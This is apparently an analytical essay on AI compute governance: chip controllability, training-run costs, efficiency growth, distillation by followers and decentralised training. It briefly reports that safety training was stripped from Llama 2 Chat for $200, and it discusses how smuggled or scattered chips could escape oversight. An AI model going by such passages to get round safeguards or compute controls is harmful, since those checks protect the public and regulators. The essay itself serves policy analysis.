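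A company's power to refuse access lasts only as long as its lead over competitors. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. After that, a refusal from Anthropic would have little effect unless the others also refused. But a company that stays ahead gets a new lead with each model. A user who is always six months behind will eventually get every capability, but only after it has stopped being an advantage. In computer security, six months is long enough to repair a system or break into it.

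### Making money from every model

Control over a model may not last, but the hardware remains necessary. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the AI market, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed to build one | Who gains besides the chip and compute providers |
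|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that make applications or already reach many customers |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Some application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Largely, except in specialised fields | Low | Companies with valuable data in a particular industry |
| Big AI | No | High | The leading AI developers |

In Generic AI, models resemble off-patent medicines, which many manufacturers can make cheaply. In Brent Crude AI, named after a grade of oil, buyers don't care whose model they use, but only very large companies can afford to produce one. Specialized Frontiers has many leaders, each with an advantage in a field such as medicine or engineering. Big AI continues the trend towards larger and more expensive models. Gahntz considers it the only one of the four scenarios that would justify investors' current valuations of the leading developers.

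Chip and compute providers gain whether AI models are scarce or plentiful. If models stay scarce and expensive, developers need enormous data centres to build them. If models become cheap and plentiful, people use them more, which also requires chips. The providers may even prefer cheap models. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models too early. *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (董洁林, 2026), a Chinese commentary on competition between China and the US, observes that Nvidia and the cloud companies want models to spread because this increases demand for computing and hosting. According to the commentary, Chinese open models account for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but less than 4 per cent of users' spending on Vercel, an American platform for software developers. The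 companies that train the models pay for the training, but much of the revenue goes to the suppliers of chips and cloud services.

However, a supplier can earn a lot from customers who would leave as soon as it tried to dictate to them. Gahntz's scenarios show who is likely to get the money, but whether that money brings power depends on how hard it is for customers to leave. A company that has built its software around one cloud's tools may need months to move, which gives the cloud's owner some control over prices and terms. Gahntz therefore recommends rules that make cloud services work together and make switching easier, and thinks they would be useful in nearly every scenario. If many people moved their work to models on their own machines, cloud owners would lose some of this control, although those machines would still need chips from a supplier.

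### What limits the owners

The owners' power is limited because they compete with one another, the price of AI is falling, large customers can change suppliers, and governments can tax and regulate all the owners. These limits work much better against some kinds of power than others.

Competition between AI companies works best against gatekeeping and high prices. A model that only one company has may have rivals within about a year. Competition may also help prevent a coup, because people with similar AI systems can resist one another. However, rivalry between armies could lead them to deploy autonomous weapons too soon. Competition does little for workers, because when companies compete to sell AI labour, its price falls and employers have more reason to use it instead of people.

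Falling prices have similarly uneven effects. By 董洁林's figures, output at the level of GPT-4 became about a hundred times cheaper in three years. This helps anyone who needs that level of capability, but it doesn't help much in a contest against someone with a far better model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Losing access to the best model is a nuisance if the gap is small, but if it is large and progress is fast, countries without access could fall far behind, and the United States would have more reason to deny them access.

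Switching worked fairly well in June. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for eighteen days, but they could use the company's older models or go to OpenAI. Customers that needed the best model had a harder time, since the government was restricting OpenAI's newest one too. Switching doesn't help someone who has lost a job to AI, because that person was not a customer.

States are the strongest limit on companies. The June order took the best products of one of the world's most valuable companies off the market in a single evening. Governments can also tax AI profits and spend the money on their citizens, as Norway does with its oil revenue. Drago and Laine doubt that this would be easy, because a country that taxed AI heavily could fall behind one that did not. Democratic governments also have a reason to share the money with people who have lost their jobs, because those people can still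 vote.

Most of the world's people cannot vote in American elections, and their governments have much less influence over American AI companies than the US government does. Winter-Levy and co-authors advise these governments to find a part of the AI supply chain that the United States cannot do without, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan has with TSMC. Taiwan's position goes back to semiconductor investments it made in the early 1980s, long before anyone could have known they would matter for AI.

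## Why does needing so much compute make AI easier to control?

The most capable AI models take so much compute that their developers need large data centres, full of chips that only a few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on two main premises. The first is that developers need a great deal of compute to build frontier models and to run them for many users. The second is that governments can monitor and restrict compute more easily than anything else that goes into AI, because they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because its supply chain is concentrated. If both are true, a government can influence advanced AI by controlling chips.

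People who agree on little else in AI policy accept the second premise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an international halt to frontier AI and would use these four properties to enforce it. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an article in the newsletter *From the New World*, is hostile to most AI regulation but agrees that hardware is by far the easiest input to restrict. They disagree about whether anyone should use hardware to control AI.

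### Four properties of chips

A large AI data centre is detectable because it can cover several football fields and needs building permits, heavy cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. An owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site, but Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Small numbers of chips are much easier to hide, as chip smuggling into China shows.

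Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is used for, since most large ones do ordinary computing and a satellite image can't show which model is running inside. But a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out, as Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. Chips that serve a model to the public have constant traffic, while chips that train one usually read data stored on the site. The operator can therefore often tell training from inference without reading anyone's data.

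Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has them can stop others from using them, by disconnecting them from the network or the power supply. But this gives control to the holder, who may not be the government. A government can order a cloud company on its own territory to drop a customer, or it can block a sale before the chips leave the country. Once an uncooperative owner abroad has the chips, that owner decides who can use them.

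Compute is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. A law can therefore set a numerical limit. From the New World considers this an advantage because a numerical limit treats all companies alike, whereas an agency that hands out licences may favour established firms over start-ups. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, however. Sastry and colleagues call it a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

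The concentrated supply chain makes the other three properties more useful. TSMC is the one leading chip manufacturer, and ASML is the only company that makes its most advanced machines, so a government has few companies to ask where chips have gone. Newcomers can't easily replace them, because the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

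Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other inputs to AI, and with the trained model that comes out at the end.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

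These ratings are judgements, and some of them average very different cases. OpenAI can shut a customer out of a closed model, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Published algorithms are just as hard to recall. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, and failed. To control talent, governments would have to decide which researchers matter and limit where they work or what they study, which most democracies rightly avoid.

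The trained model is the weakest point in compute governance. A training run may occupy a huge data centre for months, but it produces a file. Anyone who copies that file benefits from all that compute without owning any of the chips used to train it.

### The size of a large training run

Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. An H100 chip running at 30 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion operations per second performs about 297 trillion per second, so a single chip would need about 94 million hours to reach the threshold. A developer can shorten the run by using more chips, but then needs more power. The power figures below assume 1,450 watts per chip, including supporting equipment.

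| Number of H100s | Time for 10^26 operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly 11 years | 1.45 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 13 months | 14.5 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 39 days | 145 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 H100s, enough to finish the training run in 39 days, would use as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. Only about 140 data centres in the world could draw more than 100 megawatts in 2023, according to an estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could use 10,000 H100s, which need no more power than many factories. But the run would then take more than a year, and competitors might well have released a better model by the time it finished. Newer chips make hiding a little easier, because about 40,000 of Nvidia's GB200s could finish the run in the same 39 days with around 84 megawatts.

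In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). 94 million hours would cost about $260 million at the transaction price or $330 million at the advertised price. This covers only the final run, not the earlier experiments or the staff. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, but their calculation was for a run the size of GPT-4's, which needed only a fifth as many operations. At their assumed price of $5.60 an hour, 10^26 operations would have cost about $520 million.

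Few organisations can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so a rule that starts at that threshold leaves out individuals, university laboratories and nearly all start-ups. The regulator then has only a few companies to watch.

Smuggling is a serious problem for this reasoning. Smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If these were in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in about six days. They are almost certainly spread over many sites, and many may be in use for other work, but even a tenth of them could perform that many operations in two months. Export controls have made it harder and more expensive for Chinese developers to get chips, but they haven't kept China below this threshold.

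### Running models at scale

The argument applies to running models as well as training them. Sastry and colleagues say that serving a popular model takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres, because household computers can't run the largest models efficiently for many users. The more widely a company deploys a model, the more chips it needs and the easier the company is to find.

The same is true of AI workers. Suppose again that one H100 can do the work of one person. A million AI workers would need about 1.45 gigawatts, three-quarters of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Twenty would need 29 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply without anyone noticing.

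Compute governance can limit how much AI labour someone has, but it can do little to stop them from having any. It is therefore better suited to dangers that require a lot of AI labour. A company that wanted to replace most of a country's workforce, or a ruler who wanted AI to monitor every citizen, would need enormous numbers of chips, while a criminal who wanted help with one computer virus would need far fewer. The actors with the most compute are also the easiest to see, which is encouraging if the concern is power over other people.

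Sastry and colleagues don't think it is enough to regulate how people use finished models, which is how governments regulate most products. Each copy needs so little compute that it can run almost anywhere, and thieves can steal even a closed model. A model could also do serious harm inside the company that built it, before any customer uses it. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to oversee development too, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention covers ingredients as well as finished weapons.

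### Three conditions

Sastry and colleagues say that compute governance works better when three conditions hold: reaching a given capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. If a dangerous capability needs little compute, a limit on large training runs will miss it. If compute is cheap, too many people can afford it. And if developers can do the work on scattered machines, there is no large site to find.

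The first condition holds for general-purpose frontier models but fails for some specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of the threshold in the executive order. A hundred H100s could do that in 39 days for about $260,000. A similar model that helped someone design a pathogen could therefore fall outside any rule aimed at giant data centres. To address this, the executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But this lower threshold also covers much harmless research and is much harder to enforce, because so many laboratories can reach it.

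Changing a finished model can cost even less. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, using one chip and $200.

The evidence on cost is mixed. The average rental price of an H100 fell by more than half, from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. This weakens the condition that compute be expensive. But most of the fall came before mid-2025, and supply has since become tight. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year contracts rose almost 40 per cent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for rent without a long contract were sold out. During that shortage, even a developer with $260 million to spend would have had to negotiate with one of a few suppliers, and that supplier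 would have known who the customer was.

However, chip rental prices don't show how expensive it is to use AI. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rental prices and token prices moved in opposite directions during the year. A regulator who tracked only chip prices could misjudge how quickly AI was spreading.

The biggest training runs still need large data centres, mainly because the chips must exchange so much data that slow connections between distant sites would hold them up. Barnett and Scher nevertheless think compute governance may not remain useful. Developers may learn to do more with less compute or to split training between sites, and more countries may learn to make their own chips. Barnett and Scher also list questions that anyone enforcing a halt would have to answer, including how many AI chips governments could not quickly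 locate and whether someone could use gaming cards for dangerous purposes.

### The comparison with uranium

Supporters of compute governance often compare chips with uranium. To make a nuclear weapon from uranium, a country must mine the ore, process it into yellowcake powder, and enrich it, which means raising the proportion of the form that sustains a chain reaction. Low enrichment is enough for most power stations, while weapons need much more. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge, one of the machines that enrich uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Both facilities are expensive and hard to build, and both can make something useful or dangerous, depending on how far the owner takes the process.

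Governments have controlled nuclear material for decades, largely by accounting for it. Inspectors track it from the mine to the reactor using serial numbers, seals and remote monitoring. They also estimate a country's "breakout time", the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Barnett and Scher want similar estimates for AI, such as how long a country would take to build a secret data centre or produce its own advanced chips. The table above gives part of such an estimate for a country that already has chips. With 100,000 hidden H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 39 days.

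Controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well. Few countries have the weapons, and no terrorist has ever used one, although North Korea built its own despite the controls. But countries developed these controls over several decades in response to international crises, and they may not have that long to develop controls for AI.

Uranium is also easier to detect than AI chips, because detectors at a port can pick up its radioactivity, while a crate of chips looks much like a crate of other electronics. A copied model is ready to run, whereas the design of a nuclear weapon is of little use to someone without the material. Sastry and colleagues accept both points, and take the second as a reason to establish controls before the weights of dangerous models become widely available.

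For ordinary people, the most important difference between uranium and AI chips is that chips are general-purpose. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, weapons and electricity. Inspectors can make sure that a country's uranium goes only to power stations, and then nobody needs to know what people do with the electricity. But the same chip can train a model that designs viruses, translate a novel or help a hospital read scans, so a government that wants to prevent only the dangerous uses has to find out what users are doing. Nobody has yet shown how to identify the dangerous uses reliably without intruding on everyone else.

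Heim and colleagues argue that governments should cover only industrial-scale compute and exempt consumer devices. Identity checks would apply only to cloud customers who buy very large amounts of compute directly. A regulator would then need to know about a few dozen training runs a year and could leave almost everyone else alone.

This answer is convincing for training but less so for inference. Most people who use a frontier model rely on an industrial-scale data centre, even if they type their questions on an exempt laptop. A regulator could learn how many chips were serving a model without seeing what anyone asked it, but to stop harmful uses, someone would have to examine the questions and answers. The objection is therefore weak against rules that count chips or require developers to report large training runs, and much stronger against rules that decide what people may do with AI.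 From the New World doubts that a government would stop at counting, because states rarely demand detailed records of something without going on to interfere with it.

### Control depends on concentration

Compute is easier to control when few companies make it and few own it. But one reason to control it is that those companies might otherwise have too much power. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have looked for ways to bring more competitors into the markets for chips and cloud computing. If they succeeded, customers would depend less on Nvidia or Amazon, but a regulator would have more companies to watch and would find it harder to cut off anyone's access to compute.

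Those who want strict controls may even want more concentration. Barnett and Scher ask how to make AI development in the United States more centralised, and whether governments should gather chips into a few locations to prevent smuggling and secret use. Their aim is to prevent human extinction, and they count authoritarian rule among the dangers to avoid. But anyone who took over such a system would find most of the world's AI compute already in one place, which is why some opponents fear strict controls could lead to permanent authoritarian rule.

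Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that compute providers did not seem to be using their position for political ends, though they might in future. They compared the providers' position with the influence social media companies have over what people can say on their platforms.

Control doesn't require ownership of compute to be as concentrated as it is now, so the conflict between controlling AI and distributing power is less severe than it first appears. If 500 companies, universities and governments shared equally the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025, each would have 32,000, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about four months. Each would need around 46 megawatts, so their data centres would still be easy to find, and a regulator could reasonably keep track of 500 owners. No owner would have a share close to Google's present one. But all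 500 would still need new chips from TSMC, and TSMC would still need machines from ASML, so the governments with influence over those two companies could decide which owners were able to replace their chips.

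## What happens to control as the same capability gets cheaper to train?

Large training runs are easy to find, but the run needed for any given capability gets smaller every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give two examples in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price.

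Keeping a capability scarce by controlling chips therefore gets harder for governments each year. But falling costs also help the companies that already spend the most, and those companies remain easy to find.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe both sides of this with a small model. A developer invests i dollars in training compute. Hardware price performance, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys, so the compute budget is b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how well a model performs after that many operations, so p = f_a(b). Together these give:

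p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something useful the model can do as a result, such as fixing a program.

Hardware and algorithms both improve over time. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet every nine months. Pilz and colleagues call the combined improvement an increase in compute efficiency. It has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less and more people can afford it, and a performance effect, because a given investment buys a better model. Both effects describe the same shift in the curve of performance against investment, which can be read sideways as cheaper access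 or upwards as higher performance.

Suppose that a large AI company, a medium-sized business and an individual each spend a fixed amount on training every year, and that a certain capability appears only above some level of performance. At first, none of them can reach that level. As training becomes more efficient, the large company reaches it first, then the business, and finally the individual. Other capabilities spread in the same order, so by the time the individual has this one, the company has moved on to others that the individual will not have for years.

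The biggest spenders have increased their spending. AI companies' investment in training compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. This widens the gap between companies and individuals, although individuals still get each capability eventually.

### When a bigger budget stops helping

For some tasks there is a limit to how good a model can usefully be, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from spending more to improve them. A leading developer stops pulling ahead once it reaches the ceiling, and the others catch up as their costs continue to fall.

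The distribution of power depends heavily on whether there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Someone whose local model can fill in a tax return correctly loses nothing when a large company has a better one. But in a contest, a model has to be better than the opponent's. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of financial trading, where a trader with a tiny speed advantage can take most of the profit, and court cases, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument.

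A leader can also keep its position after losing its technical advantage. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it inconvenient for customers to switch even to an equally good rival. A leader can use early profits to reach economies of scale that later entrants lack. Even when everyone has an equally good model, the owner of more chips can run more copies of it.

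The model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from new methods, which is doubtful. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Some large companies also design their own chips, and probably pay less to use them than outside customers do. Both f_a and f_h are higher for these companies than for everyone else.

### How fast is efficiency growing?

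It is hard to measure algorithmic progress because frontier developers use better algorithms and more compute at the same time, so it is unclear which of them made a new model better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to separate the two. They combine the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and assume that it depends on training operations, F, as follows:

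C = k ln F + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms, not the compute budget as in the earlier model. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compare models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, which were trained by the same method but with different amounts of compute. The estimates average 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) a year, or about six.

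This figure is very uncertain. Estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because the three generations of Llama give different values of k. Llama 2 implies a fourfold improvement and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an earlier estimate of threefold a year, and estimates that chips deliver about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year. Sixfold is a reasonable central figure, but the true rate could plausibly be half or double that.

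Progress may have become much faster in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each one predicts text before the later stages of training. The text was OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

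Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so the steep fall does not mean that efficiency is growing seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the fall is steep partly because it was delayed, and the pace may not last.

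As Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. The omission is large. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A broader measure, Epoch AI's index of many tests, changed less abruptly. Using data up to December 2025, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

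### How long does it take to catch up?

Suppose that a leader has R times as much training compute as a follower, and that algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year. After t years, each of the follower's operations achieves as much as g^t operations do today. The follower matches today's leader when g^t = R, which gives:

t = ln R / ln g

| Growth in efficiency per year | 10 times less compute | 100 times less | 1,000 times less |
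|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Twentyfold | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

A large compute advantage gives the leader only a short lead in time. At sixfold annual growth, a leader with ten times the follower's compute is 1.3 years ahead, and it would need a hundred times the follower's compute to double that lead. If the gap is measured in dollars, the follower also benefits from cheaper chips. They raise the annual growth by a factor of 1.3, to 7.8, which shortens the lead from a tenfold gap to 1.1 years.

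The formula assumes that the follower's budget stays the same, both sides have equally good methods, and neither runs short of data. If the leader has private methods that are three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is effectively thirtyfold, and the wait rises to 1.9 years. The leader may also improve its methods faster, because it can use its own best models for research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has probably already passed the point where AI doubles the speed of its progress. This would not delay a follower in reaching Anthropic's present level, but Anthropic would be much further ahead by then.

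Ho and colleagues also assumed the same rate of progress at every scale, because they did not have enough data to test for differences, but many new methods help more at some scales than at others. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. In the example, the design saves a tenth of the compute in a training run of 10^20 operations and three-quarters in a run of 10^25. A follower with a small budget would then gain less from the method than the leader did.

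### Why followers are closer than that

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an estimated four months in 2026, far less than the 1.3 years in the table. This is partly because followers' budgets grow too. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that the compute gap between Chinese and American developers has not changed much over time, so the followers' compute has grown about as fast as the leaders'. If a follower triples its compute every year while its algorithms become six times as efficient, its effective compute grows eighteenfold a year, which closes a tenfold gap with today's leader in about ten months.

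The scores that Ho and colleagues calculated lead to a similar result. With k at 0.168, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.39 points. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 points a year, so the follower is about eight months behind. That is roughly the time between the releases of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and its GPT-5 in August 2025.

Followers can also learn from leaders. Epoch AI considers how much this helps a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

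Other developers can sometimes copy a method from very little information. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, before Google DeepMind had published the details. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10^24 operations in total to train. That is perhaps a tenth as many as o1 took, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

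Methods spread when researchers change jobs or gossip, which helps leaders as well as followers. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers, and it can hire from smaller developers more easily than they can hire from it. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Copying and staff moves help a follower keep its methods up to date, but they don't make up for having a tenth of the leader's chips.

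Distillation helps followers more. A developer asks a stronger model many questions, then trains a weaker model on the answers. This can transfer a lot of capability with little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on MATH, a test of mathematical problems, against 97.3 per cent for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost much more, scoring 28.9 per cent against R1's 79.8 on the harder problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

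Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens this way, far more than DeepSeek needed for its small models. It guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by several times, but probably not by ten times unless the follower cares only about a few narrow skills. Distilled models can do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks, and a developer that wants strong reasoning still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning itself.

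If distillation saves a follower three-quarters of the compute, a tenfold gap shrinks to 2.5-fold. At eighteenfold growth a year, the follower closes the remaining gap in just under four months. This is close to the measured lag, but every input is rough, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the calculation shows that growing budgets and distillation could plausibly account for the difference. It does not count distillation twice, because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

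Followers who rely on distillation also depend on the leader, because they can copy only a model they can query, and the leader decides who may query it. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen selected organisations, it kept the model from competitors as well as from criminals. A leader that did this with every new model would lose sales, but it could push its followers back towards the longer waits in the table. It could not prevent distillation from an open-weight model such as R1.

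### Training on scattered machines

So far, developers who reproduce an existing capability have needed less compute than the first developer to reach it, but they have still needed that compute in one place. If developers could train models on chips spread across many sites, even a large training run might be hard to detect.

Slow connections between sites make decentralized training difficult. During training, each chip works through some of the data, and the chips then combine their small corrections to the model's weights. They do this several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Newer methods let each group of chips work longer between exchanges, or compress what it sends.

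*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two uses of these methods. A hyperscaler could spread one training run over several of its own data centres, or volunteers could train a model together over the internet with nobody in charge.

A hyperscaler would spread a training run over many sites mainly to find enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Such a run would not be hard to govern, because each site would draw more than 800 megawatts on average and all of them would belong to the same company or its suppliers.

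Volunteers have trained much smaller models. *Agora* (2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens of text. Anyone could join, and over 40 days 330 contributors provided machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The model learned about as well as one trained in the ordinary way, even though machines kept dropping out.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 2.6 × 10^22 operations for Pluralis-8B. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, roughly 4,000 times as many. About 25 H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak could have trained Pluralis-8B in the same 40 days. To reach 10^26 operations in that time, the project would have needed around 1.3 million machines like the ones it used.

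*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes what is probably the largest training run over the internet so far, which was also open to anyone. Its model has 72 billion parameters, compared with 10 billion for INTELLECT-1 and 40 billion for Consilience, which both approved their participants in advance. INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens. If Covenant-72B used about as many, its training took about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half a per cent of 10^26. The model performed about as well as some models of similar size trained in data centres, though the data and training methods differed too much for an exact comparison.

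Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that decentralized training projects have been growing about twentyfold a year. At that rate, runs would grow from the size of Covenant-72B to 10^26 operations in less than two years. Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically possible, but that developers are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade. A project can grow twentyfold by going from 300 machines to 6,000, but persuading a million people to leave their graphics cards running would be much harder.

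Training over the internet would still be hard to regulate, because there is no single site to inspect and no owner to fine. In Agora's design, no participant holds the complete weights, so there is also nobody a government could order to hand over or delete the model. But the participants can run the model only together, so they lack the independence of someone with a local model.

These methods could matter sooner to someone who already has a lot of chips and wants to hide them. An owner of smuggled chips in China, for example, could use them together in a large training run without putting them all in one building that a satellite could find.

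### What a government can still control

Suppose some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. The following table shows how that changes if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year while the chip and its price stay fixed, at an H100 for the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 39-day run | Power | Rental cost |
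|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 145 megawatts | $260 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 | 24 megawatts | $43 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 | 4 megawatts | $7 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 460 | 670 kilowatts | $1.2 million |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 77 | 110 kilowatts | $200,000 |

After three years, a training run that had needed the electricity of more than 100,000 homes would need that of about 500. A project the size of Covenant-72B could then do the run over the internet. If efficiency grew only threefold a year, the same drop would take nearly five years, so slower progress would only delay the problem.

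A government that wanted to keep this capability out of reach would have to lower its compute limit every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly says that inspectors must either monitor more and more compute over time or monitor a great deal from the start. With the limit at 10^26 operations, they would be watching a few companies, but by the fourth year they would be watching anyone with 77 chips, including many universities and small businesses with no interest in anything dangerous. The government would need much more power over ordinary users to maintain the same restriction.

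A regulator that looked only for training runs above a fixed limit of 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110, could miss frontier models. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

Control over the leading developers should last longer. As long as extra compute improves models, the developers with the most compute will usually reach new capabilities first, and they will still need data centres that are easy to find. A regulator that tracked the largest developers, however much compute they used, would still see most new capabilities early. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest investors can address the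 most severe risks, at least for a time.

The usefulness of early warning depends on what people can do before the capability spreads. In computer security, a few months' warning lets defenders find and repair flaws. Biology may be harder, because even with a very good protein model, defenders might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. If no defence is possible, a government can use early warning only to predict when it will lose control.

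If a government tried to gain time by ordering the leading developers to stop, a follower with a tenth of their compute would reach the same level in 1.3 years, or sooner if its budget grew, and the government would then have to stop the follower too. Each year of the pause would bring a larger number of smaller developers that it had to stop, some of them in countries where it had no authority.

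## What can people run on their own hardware, and how independent does it make them?

Anyone with a gaming graphics card or a good laptop can run a model that cost millions of dollars to train. The best models that fit on such machines reach a given test score about nine months after frontier models do. But one machine can do only a tiny fraction of the work a data centre can, and its owner still relies on other people to release the models.

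### What fits on a home machine

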